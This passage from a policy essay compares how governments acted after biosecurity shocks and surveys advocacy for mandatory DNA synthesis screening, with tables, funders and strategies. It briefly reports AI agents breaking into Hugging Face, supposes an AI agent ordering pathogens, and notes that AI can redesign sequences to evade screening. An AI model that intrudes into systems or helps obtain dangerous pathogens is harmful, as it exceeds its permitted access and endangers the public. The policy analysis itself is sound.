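The European Union (EU) has proposed going further. In December 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the *European Biotech Act* (2025), a regulation to strengthen the biotechnology and biomanufacturing sectors, particularly in health. It aims mainly to make them more competitive, through faster clinical trials and more money for young companies. Its biosecurity part would introduce common rules against misuse, including duties to screen and report on certain high-risk products and on benchtop synthesizers, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. An advisory group would watch for new dangers, including those from AI models.

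| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Screening rules | Voluntary guidance since 2024 | Binding duties, if the proposal becomes law |
| Where the rules belong | A national security strategy | A law to help the biotechnology industry |
| AI in biology | A government institute tests models, and ministers are considering legislation | An advisory group would monitor the risks |
| Next step | A decision by about July 2027 on making the guidance law | Parliament and the member states must agree on a text |

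Putting biosecurity in an industrial law makes sense in the EU because its treaties leave national security to the member states but let the EU regulate its single market. An EU regulation would bind companies directly, whereas the American policy of November 2026 depends on research grants. That dependence is the largest gap in the American rules, and an EU regulation would close it, at least for companies selling in Europe.

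The disadvantage is that the screening rules can move only as fast as the large bill that contains them, which is mostly about other things. Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* (2026) reported that by the middle of 2026 serious negotiations on the regulation had not begun, and legislators were still waiting for official translations. A smaller companion law moved faster. Member states agreed their position on it in June, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul*, and in November the Parliament voted on its rules for genetically modified microbes. Save Our Seeds' *GM microbes* (2026), from a group that campaigns against such organisms, calls the vote a weakening of existing protections. The vote did not advance the screening rules, which are in the regulation, though a report that "Parliament voted on the Biotech Act" could easily give that impression.

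The screening rules have attracted little attention. When a committee of Austria's upper house discussed the Biotech Act on October 7, all the parties supported its aims. Members worried about bureaucracy, laboratory-grown meat, the shortage of skilled staff, lower standards and the growing power of the Commission. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026), an account of the debate, does not mention screening. The lack of attention probably helps the rules for now, since nobody is organizing against them, but negotiators could trade them away later if they need a concession and no government cares much about screening.

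Even if Britain and the EU both adopt binding rules, much of the world will have none. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known DNA suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. Many poorer countries have never considered the subject, so Zakaria and colleagues propose letting suppliers there adopt screening in steps. No treaty on screening is under negotiation, but Britain and the EU have begun to compare their approaches, in a technical meeting that covered screening.

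### Do timetables hold attention better than crises?

Timetables seem to keep a subject on governments' agendas. The protocol talks lasted six and a half years without an attack to drive them, and the pandemic talks continued after most voters had stopped thinking about Covid-19. British officials must report on DNA screening every July, even if they have only done a survey. Unlike a bill in Congress, an EU proposal remains under consideration after an election unless the Commission withdraws it.

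But a policy window requires more than attention. Diplomats met every year on biological weapons for two decades after 2002 and adopted no binding checks. A schedule of meetings can even make it easier to delay. The negotiators who saw no reason to rush the annex knew that another session was coming and that missing the date would do their governments very little harm.

Crises lead to faster decisions when one government can act alone, as the United States did within weeks of the anthrax letters. When many governments must agree, a crisis mostly makes a deal more valuable without changing what each side wants from it. This may be why neither the anthrax letters nor the Ebola emergency of 2026 moved the talks then under way forward. Covid-19 did lead governments to start a negotiation, but that required a disaster that affected every country at once.

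The deadlines that worked best in the earlier American cases carried a penalty, such as the expiry of the drug-review fees that Congress renewed in the 2002 bioterrorism act. Neither the pandemic annex nor the British decision on screening has such a penalty. The EU's rules come closest to having one, because industry wants the rest of the Biotech Act and governments will be under pressure to pass it. But the biosecurity part will have to wait until the clinical-trial rules are ready, whatever happens in biology in the meantime.

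## How the windows closed: the cases compared

The table below shows how long governments took to act in each case, what closed the window and what remains. An act counts as binding if someone had to obey it or if it gave an agency money to spend, so voluntary guidance does not count. Each interval runs from the opening event to the date a government signed or published the act. Britain's strategy and the EU's Biotech Act have no row because no single event prompted either.

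| Opening event | First binding act | Months between | What closed the window | What stood after five years, or stands now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia admits the Soviet weapons program, 1992 | None | – | The United States rejected the inspection protocol in 2001 | Regular meetings and a working group |
| Plague bacteria ordered by mail, May 1995 | Antiterrorism act, April 1996 | 11 (23 until the transfer rule applied) | Congress had passed a law | The transfer rule, later part of the select agent controls |
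| Anthrax letters, September 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act, October 2001 | 1 | Three laws, then a hurricane and bird flu | Select agent controls, the stockpile and BARDA |
| Poliovirus made from purchased DNA, July 2002 | Screening policy, November 2026 | 292 (303 until full force) | Voluntary guidance in 2010; a new window opened in 2023 | The 2026 policy, which takes effect in stages |
| Bird-flu papers, December 2011 | Policy on dual-use research, March 2012 | 3 | The policy itself | The policy, since replaced |
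| Ebola epidemic, March 2014 | Emergency funding, December 2014 | 9 | The money ran out in 2019 | A small increase in the CDC's regular budget |
| Laboratory accidents, June 2014 | Funding pause, October 2014 | 4 | A new review system in 2017 | The review system, since replaced |
| Covid-19, December 2019 (research rules) | Suspension of funding, May 2025 | 65 | Still open | The ban of July 2026, without full instructions |
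| Covid-19 (preparedness money) | American Rescue Plan, March 2021 | 15 | Democrats lost a vote they needed | A nearly empty White House office |
| Covid-19 (pandemic agreement) | None | – | Still open | A treaty text without legal force |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 11 | A new president in January 2025 | Testing institutes and company policies |
| AI companies' letter on screening, June 2026 | None by mid-November 2026 | – | The bills expire in early January 2027 | Two bills in committee |

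Choosing the starting dates involves some judgment, and the choice matters most for DNA screening. The new policy came 292 months after the poliovirus experiment, 245 months after *The Guardian* bought its piece of smallpox DNA, 47 months after ChatGPT's release and 18 months after Trump's order. Counting from the experiment measures how long the government had known about the problem, while counting from the order measures how long officials took once a president had told them to act. NTI expects the policy to take full effect in October 2027, more than 25 years after the experiment.

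The term "binding" also needs care. The smallpox law of December 2004 came only 29 months after the poliovirus experiment, but it did not require sellers to check orders. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) is harder to classify, because its condition on research grants was due to take effect nine days before Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

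### How long attention lasts

Nine of the twelve rows include a binding act. Seven of these acts came within 15 months, and the median is 11 months. The other two took more than five years. Most of the quick acts relied on earlier work, such as the Clinton administration's proposals on possession or the 2004 list of worrying experiments.

Political scientists have described how attention fades, but there seems to be no agreed figure for how long politicians stay interested after a focusing event. Anthony Downs divided his issue-attention cycle into five stages but did not say how long they last. Research that Signé reviews suggests that social media make public attention rise faster and fade sooner. But legislators also work to a calendar of budgets and elections, so their interest may last longer than the public's or return on a predictable date.

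Mehta and Hopkins's list of federal actions on DNA screening gives a rough measure of government interest in that one subject. Three of the 18 actions since 2022 came in the autumn of that year, before ChatGPT's release, including a letter from Representative Anna Eshoo urging White House officials to deal with biosecurity risks from AI. Four followed in 2023 and seven in 2024, five of them between mid-February and the end of April. The list then has no federal action for more than seven months, which included the presidential election and the change of administration. Three more came in April and May 2025, followed by another gap of almost nine months.

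Interest in screening therefore came in bursts of a few months, within a period of several years when the subject never quite disappeared. An advocate looking only at the winter of 2024–25 would have thought the window had closed. But the list includes only documents, and officials may have been writing the next one during a gap. The White House owed a new screening policy during most of the second gap.

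### Partial and voluntary measures

A government that has adopted one measure often finds it harder to adopt the next. Officials can point to what they have already done, and critics then have to show that it failed, which may take years. The staff who could write a better rule may also be busy running the existing one. Signé describes a version of Kingdon's framework that treats existing programs as a separate stream, because they make some new policies easier and others harder.

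The 2012 policy that followed the bird-flu papers is the clearest example of this. Project BioShield counts against the explanation, because Congress repaired it within two and a half years without being prompted by a new attack. BioShield had a visible fault, and related programs were about to expire.

Voluntary measures can be even harder to replace than a weak law, because any improvement becomes evidence that a law is unnecessary. The clearest American example is the federal guidance on DNA screening, which HHS left unchanged for 13 years.

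The guidance also weakened without anyone changing it. Political scientists call this policy drift, in which a rule does less than it used to because circumstances change while its text stays the same. Mehta and Hopkins note that customers increasingly bought shorter pieces of DNA, which the guidance did not cover. Drift is easy to miss because there is no vote or announcement to report.

*To Ban or Not to Ban* (Asiamah 2025) describes a similar process in British farming. In 2019 the EU adopted a ban on routinely giving antibiotics to whole groups of animals to prevent disease, a practice that encourages resistant bacteria. The ban took effect in January 2022, after Britain had left the EU, so British ministers had to decide whether to copy it. George Eustice, a minister, had assured Parliament in 2018 that Britain would have a ban. Campaigners had a detailed proposal and strong scientific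 evidence, and Brexit had freed the government to write its own rules. Conservative governments still left the matter mainly to the industry.

Asiamah studied 30 documents from 2016 to 2023 and interviewed 13 people from industry, campaign groups and universities. British farmers had roughly halved their use of antibiotics between 2014 and 2020, and much of the argument was about this fall. The industry said it proved that voluntary targets worked. Campaigners replied that the cuts began while the EU was agreeing on its ban, and that British pig farms still used more antibiotics than Danish or Dutch ones. Neither side could settle the dispute with these figures, because nobody knew what farmers would have done if they had not expected a law.

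Ministers accepted the industry's interpretation mainly for political and trade reasons. Copying an EU rule looked like giving up the independence that Brexit was supposed to bring, and stricter standards might have put British farmers at a disadvantage in new trade deals. Political attention also moved to those deals and to recovery from Covid-19. Officials held consultations but did not act on them, so campaigners had no clear refusal to oppose.

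Asiamah uses "drift" for this gradual change in the debate, from talk of a ban to talk of trusting professionals. He concludes that Brexit looked like a policy window but lacked the substance of one. By Kingdon's definition it may not have been a window, since the political will was missing. The outcome changed in May 2024, when Britain limited preventive use to exceptional circumstances, though vets could still treat groups of animals in some cases.

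Companies that screened DNA voluntarily have since asked for a law, which suggests that voluntary measures don't permanently replace rules. Gammack, who runs one of these companies, calls the current arrangement "largely an honor system". British farmers had less reason to ask for a law, because many of their cheaper competitors were abroad, where a British ban on preventive treatment would not apply. An industry is probably more willing to give up voluntary rules when a law would also bind its competitors.

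### Money, rival crises and deadlines

Temporary funding lets a window close without anyone arguing for it, because the program shrinks on the end date unless supporters win another vote. The Ebola money is the clearest case. The state health grants that followed the anthrax letters are a counterexample. Congress renewed them in 2006, when every state had a health department that depended on the grants and could lobby for them, whereas the Ebola money mostly paid for work abroad.

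When another crisis emerges, governments shift attention, staff and sometimes money to it. The Obama administration, for example, moved unspent Ebola money to Zika. Both diseases required some of the same work, such as training people to detect outbreaks, but work planned for one region had to wait because of an emergency in another.

How a new crisis affects an older proposal depends on whether the proposal would help with that crisis. Hurricane Katrina and the spread of bird flu drew attention away from anthrax in 2005, but they also helped Congress create BARDA, because an office that develops emergency medicines is useful in an influenza pandemic too. The computer intrusions of 2026 had little to do with DNA orders and probably crowded out the screening bills in Congress.

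Deadlines give officials a reason to finish one task before others. If a deadline passes without a penalty, officials learn they can delay, and people waiting for a rule learn they can put off preparing for it. The clearest example is the pandemic agreement, whose negotiators missed two deadlines.

But a missed deadline is weak evidence that a window has closed. The American screening policy came 15 months late and was stricter than the framework it replaced. Trump's order remained in force, so officials still had to produce a policy. Negotiators at the World Health Organization, by contrast, need many governments to agree, and no one can order them to finish.

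### Changes of government, party and sponsor

The revocation of Biden's AI order after just under 15 months is the clearest example of a new government closing a window. A new government can also stop work without revoking anything. Mehta and Hopkins report that staff and budget cuts stalled important biosecurity work at HHS.

The presidency has changed hands five times since the plague order of 1995, with mixed results for inherited policies and proposals. New presidents abandoned the inspection protocol and the AI order. But they also enacted the Clinton administration's proposals on possession, finished the DNA guidance begun under Bush, and kept screening on the agenda in 2025.

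Technical work inside agencies seems to survive a change of president better than work a president has made a personal cause. Ottendorfer, Smith and Jorgensen (2026), in *Navigating change*, give an example from the CDC, where all three work. As part of the global plan to eradicate polio, the United States had promised to find laboratories that held poliovirus and make sure they stored it safely. After Trump announced the withdrawal from the World Health Organization, the CDC began designing containment rules independent of the organization. The work continued at home even though the withdrawal ended cooperation with other countries.

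Agreement becomes harder once voters associate a proposal with one party. Members of the other party then risk criticism from their own side if they support it, even if they would have liked it a few years earlier. This probably contributed to the long delay before new controls on virus research after Covid-19. But the same association helped produce the ban once Trump returned to office, so it may delay a policy only until the party that wants it wins an election. That party may then adopt a policy that is stricter than the original proposal and easier for the next president to cancel.

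A sponsor in Congress knows a bill's history, has staff who can explain it and can trade favors for votes. When the sponsor leaves, much of that knowledge and bargaining power goes too. The clearest case is the main preparedness law, which lapsed after Richard Burr retired, though his departure was not the only cause.

The bill on voluntary screening standards shows that a proposal can survive the loss of a sponsor. Representatives Yadira Caraveo, a Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Republican, sponsored it in 2024. Caraveo lost her seat that November and the bill expired, but McCormick reintroduced it in April 2025 with another Democrat, Andrea Salinas, and the House passed it in July 2026. The bill was modest, so a new sponsor took little political risk by adopting it.

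### Few cases, chosen in hindsight

The table is a biased sample because it includes only cases where someone noticed a window. It omits the salmonella attack in Oregon, because governments barely responded, and most windows that closed before anyone could use them. The median of 11 months therefore describes only governments that acted. Estimating how likely a government is to act after an attack or an accident would require a list of all such events, including those after which governments did nothing.

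The sample is also too small to separate the causes. With eight explanations and only twelve cases, almost any explanation will fit at least one case, and several usually apply at once, as they did to preparedness funding after Covid-19. We can't test whether Congress would have provided that money if one of them had been absent.

The rows are also not independent. Covid-19 opened three of the windows, and Trump's return to office affected those three, the AI order and DNA screening. If he had lost the 2024 election, half the evidence about changes of government would look different, though the mechanisms would be the same.

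Most of the cases are American, which affects some explanations more than others. Executive orders make American policy unusually easy to undo, and the Senate's 60-vote rule makes it unusually hard to write into law. Inaction in Britain is more likely to reflect ministers' priorities. Wider research on Kingdon's framework focuses less on the United States. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a review of 311 studies published from 2000 to 2014, of which 132 covered the United States and 205 covered Europe, with some covering both.

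Some of the outcomes are also provisional. Nobody can check until late 2032, after another presidential election, whether the screening policy lasted five years in full force.

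## How advocates prepare for and use a window

The governments that acted quickly in these cases mostly used existing proposals. Advocates have noticed this and do much of their work while no window is open. They draft legal text, look for sponsors, build the tools a law would need, and try to get companies and scientists to ask for the same thing. Research supports a few of these methods, but the evidence for most of them is advocates' own accounts and selected examples.

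### Legal text, sponsors and must-pass bills

Congress cannot vote on an idea such as "screen DNA orders" until someone turns it into legal text. Drafters must decide which companies the rule covers, which agency enforces it and what happens to violators, and each decision can start a long argument. Advocates who settle these arguments early can give a politician a finished bill when the issue gets attention.

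gabsherm's blog post *The Pre-Positioning Problem* gives three American examples of proposals written before a crisis and used after it. The Treasury had drafted a three-page plan for rescuing banks months before the 2008 financial collapse, and the plan set the terms on which Congress negotiated. A federal commission on cybersecurity published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the public learned of a major breach through SolarWinds software, and Congress drew on those recommendations for a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. After September 11, older surveillance proposals became the core of the USA PATRIOT Act.

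These examples are less encouraging for outside advocates than they seem. gabsherm points out that all three laws grew out of relationships inside government, and the essay presents the value of preparation as a hypothesis to test. The examples are also all successes. In a case that failed, the inspection protocol for biological weapons was ready when the anthrax letters arrived, but the United States had already rejected it and did not change its position. Having a text ready can help a government act faster if it already wants to, but does little to persuade it to act.

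Gabsherm also recommends getting to know congressional staff years in advance, because members tend to take advice from people they already trust. Advocates can also look for sponsors in both parties, so that if one loses an election, another can reintroduce the bill. Most bills also need votes from both parties in the Senate. The effect of bipartisan sponsorship alone is hard to judge, since modest bills attract it most easily, and it was not enough for the binding screening bills of 2026.

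A proposal attached to a must-pass bill can pass without a majority of its own, but the people who assemble the larger bill must agree to include it, and they have little time for anything unfinished or disputed. They can also drop it at the last moment, as party leaders did with the renewal of the preparedness law in December 2024.

Advocates who make no progress with one government can try another. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018), a review of research on Kingdon's framework, reports that entrepreneurs can have more influence in smaller governments, where one person may shape both the problem and the solution. California's screening law fits this pattern. But Cairney calls the research patchy and warns against expecting too much from a change of venue. He once treated Scotland's smoking ban as the first of potentially many such changes, but did not find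 another in ten years.

The strongest evidence that individual advocates matter comes from outside biosecurity. Vallett (2021), in *Policy entrepreneurs have more power in the policy process*, studied how American states adopted Erin's Law, which concerns teaching children about sexual abuse, and found that a policy entrepreneur's influence was the most important factor. But few legislators want to vote against such a law, and it imposes no costs on an industry, so the result may not apply to a rule that DNA companies have to pay for.

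After a government adopts a policy, someone still has to carry it out. Cairney notes that governments often adopt vague solutions while a window is open, and gives the example of British ministers who supported earlier help for people in difficulty but hardly discussed how to deliver it. The Institute for Progress' *How to Be a Policy Entrepreneur in the American Vetocracy* (2024) focuses on implementation, in a review of Jennifer Pahlka's book on how government services work in practice. (A "vetocracy" is a system in which many people can block a decision.) For DNA screening, implementation includes helping NIST test suppliers, which IBBIS and SecureDNA were already doing before the White House issued its policy.

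### NTI's collective advocacy

Officials who are not specialists may worry that a rule one group wants will hurt another. Hayley Severance, a deputy vice president at NTI, argues that these officials gain confidence when companies, universities and security experts all describe the risk the same way. NTI therefore tries to get these groups to agree on the message before taking it to governments. Its AIxBio Global Forum brings together AI developers, life scientists, biosecurity experts and officials. One of the forum's first tasks was to draft a joint statement on the most serious risks.

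NTI also runs tabletop exercises, in which senior officials work through a fictional crisis. At one Munich Security Conference, the crisis involved the misuse of AI and biology. Simulated news broadcasts make the story feel real, and participants can ask technical questions during the exercise. Severance thinks people remember a story better than a briefing, but she gives no evidence that officials who took part later changed a policy.

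If advocates build tools before a mandate, they can answer the objection that complying would be impractical or expensive. NTI developed its free screening software, the Common Mechanism, with DNA companies, so it could show officials that the companies had tested it and that screening need not cost much. NTI has tried something similar with research funders. Its *International Bio Funders Compact* commits signatories, including the vaccine funder CEPI and Sentinel Bio, to check whether the scientists they support follow good safety and security practices. Nobody has established best practices for these checks yet, so the signatories try out methods and share what works.

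This approach has two weaknesses. First, members of a broad coalition will agree most easily on demands that place little burden on them, so a forum that includes AI developers may find it easier to recommend rules for DNA sellers than limits on AI models. Second, the same message from five organizations is strong evidence only if they reached it independently. An official should give it less weight if they drafted it together or have the same donor.

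### Sentinel Bio's strategy for DNA

The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) is an unusually complete plan of this kind. Staff at Sentinel Bio wrote it, and the institute published it on June 4, a day after the open letter on mandatory screening that the institute had helped organize. The staff and their research partners had compared DNA with more than 200 other points where someone might stop a biological attack, such as pipettes and safety cabinets. They preferred DNA because most ways of engineering a dangerous pathogen require it, an order reveals the buyer and the sequence, and relatively few companies make long pieces.

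The strategy has four targets for 2030.

| Target | Reason for it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80 percent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines screen orders and customers | An attacker can otherwise find a company that doesn't | Most known suppliers have no screening that an outsider can identify |
| Attackers cannot easily tell which companies might let an order through | Uncertainty may deter them from trying | American buyers with federal grants will have to know which suppliers are certified |
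| DNA stays cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers | Researchers and companies will otherwise resist screening | AI may make customer checks much cheaper |
| 90 percent of companies identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests | Screening that misses them protects nobody | The median supplier in NIST's voluntary test caught 96.75 percent of dangerous sequences |

The 80 percent target comes partly from a model that Sentinel built with Rocco Casagrande, a biotechnologist. It simulates an attacker who may give up before ordering, find a company that doesn't screen, get past one that does, or fail and try again. The police may catch the attacker at each step. In the model, raising screening coverage from 10 to 20 percent achieves almost nothing, and the benefits grow quickly only above 50 or 60 percent. The conclusion drawn from the model is that voluntary screening will not be enough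 and that governments have to require it.

A simplified calculation shows what the targets would achieve. If 80 percent of companies screened orders and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous one, an attacker who picked a company at random would succeed 28 percent of the time. With three attempts, the chance of at least one success would rise to about 63 percent, unless a refusal led to an arrest or scared the attacker off. Reporting suspicious orders is therefore very important. The essay does not list the probabilities Sentinel used, but readers can ask for the model.

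The writers cite LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police track a stolen car, as evidence that partial coverage can work. Auto theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 percent of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars did. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because professional car thieves take the risk repeatedly, while someone planning a single attack may need only one careless seller. In Sentinel's own model, low coverage achieves almost nothing, which also suggests that partial coverage works less well for DNA than for cars.

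The American policy of November 2026 conflicts with keeping secret which companies screen. Federally funded laboratories must buy from certified suppliers, so they have to know who those suppliers are, and an attacker can probably find out too. An uncertified company might still screen, so the attacker can't be sure which companies don't. Monrad and colleagues did not discuss this problem when they welcomed the policy.

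The coverage target will also be hard to reach without China. Sentinel counts about 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, with 25 percent in the United States, 33 percent in China and 11 percent in the European Union. If all three required screening and every company complied, coverage would reach 69 percent, and the rest would have to come from other countries or from companies that screen voluntarily. Without China, coverage would be 36 percent. American purchasing rules have some influence abroad. One German company told Sentinel's staff that it had started using a better screening tool because customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

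The strategy predicts that laws and tools will reinforce each other. Legislators can require screening more easily if cheap tools exist, and a legal requirement gives companies a reason to buy or adopt them. The strategy cites a study in which checking a customer cost $1.18 with AI and $14.04 with a human reviewer, and the AI was at least about as accurate. For a new customer placing a typical gene order of $70 to $210, the human check would add between 7 and 20 percent to the price, and the AI check less than 2 percent. The lower cost of AI checks would remove much of the commercial reason not to screen, if the study's results hold for customers who are trying to deceive the reviewer.

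Companies also need to agree on what to look for. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a voluntary group that includes DNA companies and scientists, has classified more than 1.1 million sequences, and Sentinel wants regulators to adopt the consortium's standard. Sentinel also wants independent organizations to test companies regularly, because some that claimed to follow the 2024 federal framework did not screen well enough.

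Sentinel gives fairly low priority to the most interesting technical problem, which is that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence to evade screening software. An attacker doesn't need to do this while some DNA synthesis companies don't screen at all, so Sentinel favors working first on laws, customer checks and benchtop DNA synthesizers. It counts fewer than 50 people in the world working full-time on DNA screening and calls for five times as many.

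### Who funds the field

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, appears to be the largest private funder in this field that publishes its spending. A March 2026 copy of its fund page, held by Longterm Wiki, gives a total of more than 140 biosecurity grants worth over $260 million. Most of Coefficient Giving's influence depends on one source, Good Ventures, which GiveWell describes as its largest funder. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

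Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants pay for research as well as advocacy. *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, its list of grants, includes $3.43 million for a SecureBio project, $450,000 for Brown University's Pandemic Center and $2.32 million for Global Shield, which campaigns on global catastrophic risks. In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving invited new applications, starting with a form of no more than 500 words. *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity*, a notice about the call, lists policy, advocacy and building the field among the work the funder would support.

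University centers can have a wider range of funders. Georgetown University's *Funders & Supporters* lists American agencies including the CDC, NIH and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, along with the World Health Organization, the Rockefeller Foundation and Google's charitable arm. It also lists NTI, which therefore funds other people's work as well as campaigning itself.

Sentinel Bio is also a funder, and its staff have close ties to the groups around it. Tessa Alexanian, who took over its DNA program in November 2026, had spent several years building the Common Mechanism. Janika Schmitt is starting a program on laboratory services and materials. Her profile on the website of MATS, a research-training program, lists earlier fellowships at the Institute for Progress and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Such ties let a small field move quickly, but they make it harder to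 find a reviewer with no stake in the strategy.

Much of what people in this field know about advocacy is unwritten. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Policy Entrepreneurship* advises donors to fund interviews with current and former officials, because people who get policies adopted are often too busy to write down how they did it. Interviews would help, though people who succeeded may overestimate how much their methods contributed.

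### Should advocates wait for a shock?

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that a crisis may be the only way to get rapid international agreement on AI, because the United States and China are competing too hard to accept limits and other countries fear falling behind. Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis, but they think governments should prepare for one by drafting treaties in advance, agreeing which uses of AI are unacceptable, and giving their AI safety institutes formal authority in an emergency. They also recommend private channels between rival governments.

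Their precedents include the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to new rules for banks. According to Chatham House, the London institute that published the study, crises tend to put existing mechanisms to use and seldom create new ones. Wilkinson and colleagues add that past crises have often produced governance "of some kind", but not reliably good governance. These precedents have the same bias as gabsherm's, because most are crises after which governments did act.

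Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, doubts that the right shock will come. Safeguards on AI models may stop amateurs from causing small disasters, so the first visible harm could come from a determined group and be very large. Near misses will not help much either, because they rarely make national news. In one of his examples, an AI agent tries to order pathogens, but the seller becomes suspicious at the last moment. Screening would have stopped the order, and few voters would hear about the attempt.

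Leicht also thinks people may fail to connect a disaster with AI. A pathogen spreads much faster than information about where it came from, so politicians might have moved on by the time investigators learned that AI had helped someone make it. If the first shock that everyone connects with AI involves a faked video or lost jobs, it may bring in new experts and interest groups with little concern for biology. He expects the first shock to matter most, because politicians will have taken positions by the second.

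The events of 2026 support part of this. The public learned quickly that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, but OpenAI was running the agents and could identify them. A criminal using a downloaded model would not disclose the break-in. Leicht was more accurate about shocks that favor the wrong issue, since the intrusions probably drew Congress's attention away from DNA screening.

He advises getting better at identifying AI's role in a crime or disaster, and building alliances with people who care about other harms, such as unions and researchers on AI ethics. Both are useful even if no shock comes. Records of DNA orders could help investigators find who bought a sequence, though they would not show whether the buyer had used a chatbot.

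Other campaigners think the main thing lacking is political will, and that advocates should build it now. They say governments already have a long list of sensible safeguards that they do not use, and DNA screening was the standard example until November 2026. They add that an event works as a warning only for people who already have some idea of what it would mean. To anyone else, an AI system that behaves dangerously in a test may look like a software fault. Soares's doubts about what governments learned from Covid-19 are consistent with this view.

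Advocates do not always need public pressure to get a measure adopted. DNA screening became a condition of federal research funding without much public concern. Public pressure may matter more for measures that powerful companies oppose, such as limits on releasing AI models.

Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, suggests that advocates can combine these approaches by trying to increase political interest, proposing measures that also serve a government's existing goals, and preparing blueprints for a time when the government cares more. She does not expect any one organization to do all of this, but different organizations could divide the work. That seems right in principle, but in a field as small as DNA screening, a person who spends a year preparing for a crisis is not available to help with a bill that could pass now.

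### Risks and possible remedies

Vivid scenarios attract attention, which tempts advocates to choose frightening ones. Severance rejects scare tactics, yet a tabletop exercise that ends in a fictional catastrophe can leave much the same impression. Leitenberg made a similar complaint about earlier government exercises. Organizers could reduce the problem by telling participants which assumptions are doubtful. Sentinel set a better example by reporting in its strategy the negative main result of the Active Site trial, which it had helped pay for. It then bet that later trials would find otherwise, which readers can check.

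Attaching a proposal to whatever problem has attention can become dishonest. Whittlestone insists that a measure must "genuinely" serve the goal an advocate claims for it. Supporters of screening come close to breaking this standard when they present it as protection against laboratory accidents, which it does little to prevent. Politicians who later realize this may distrust both the advocate and the proposal. It is safer for advocates to say openly that they want to add the measure to a law on another subject because it is convenient.

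Preparing a proposal early reduces the risk of hasty drafting, but advocates can also keep a bad proposal for years until a window opens. Critics of the USA PATRIOT Act would say this happened with its surveillance powers. Publishing a draft early gives opponents time to find its faults, and a review date gives officials a reason to correct any that opponents missed.

Advocates find it hard to avoid depending on one party or donor. Guarding Against Pandemics lost its funding when FTX collapsed. Good Ventures could change its priorities, and a new administration can cancel government grants. Leicht warns that as American politics moved right, some AI safety groups turned toward national security and lost touch with allies they may need later. Screening advocates have done better at keeping supporters in both parties, partly because they ask for less.

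Money from industry would make the field less dependent on a few foundations, but it also creates a conflict of interest. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium began with philanthropic money and now gets part of its budget from company members, who may one day have to obey the standard it writes. Excluding DNA companies would be foolish, because they know more than anyone else about how orders work. It would be reasonable for companies to help write the standard and for NIST or another independent body to decide whether they meet it. Outside advocates also have far fewer people than the companies they may want to regulate. Gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI.

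Finally, advocates may use their limited time and influence on a safeguard that soon stops working. Short pieces of DNA are the immediate worry, because up to five times as many companies make them as make gene-length DNA. Sentinel now considers live pathogens, which DNA screening does not cover, a comparably important point of control. Its new program will also cover automated laboratories and companies that do experiments for hire.

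Monrad and colleagues reply that the work will be useful even if screening weakens, because the same methods for checking customers and setting standards could protect other parts of the supply chain. But they have not said what evidence would lead them to give screening a lower priority, and an organization that has just hired someone to lead its DNA program may find it hard to lower that priority.
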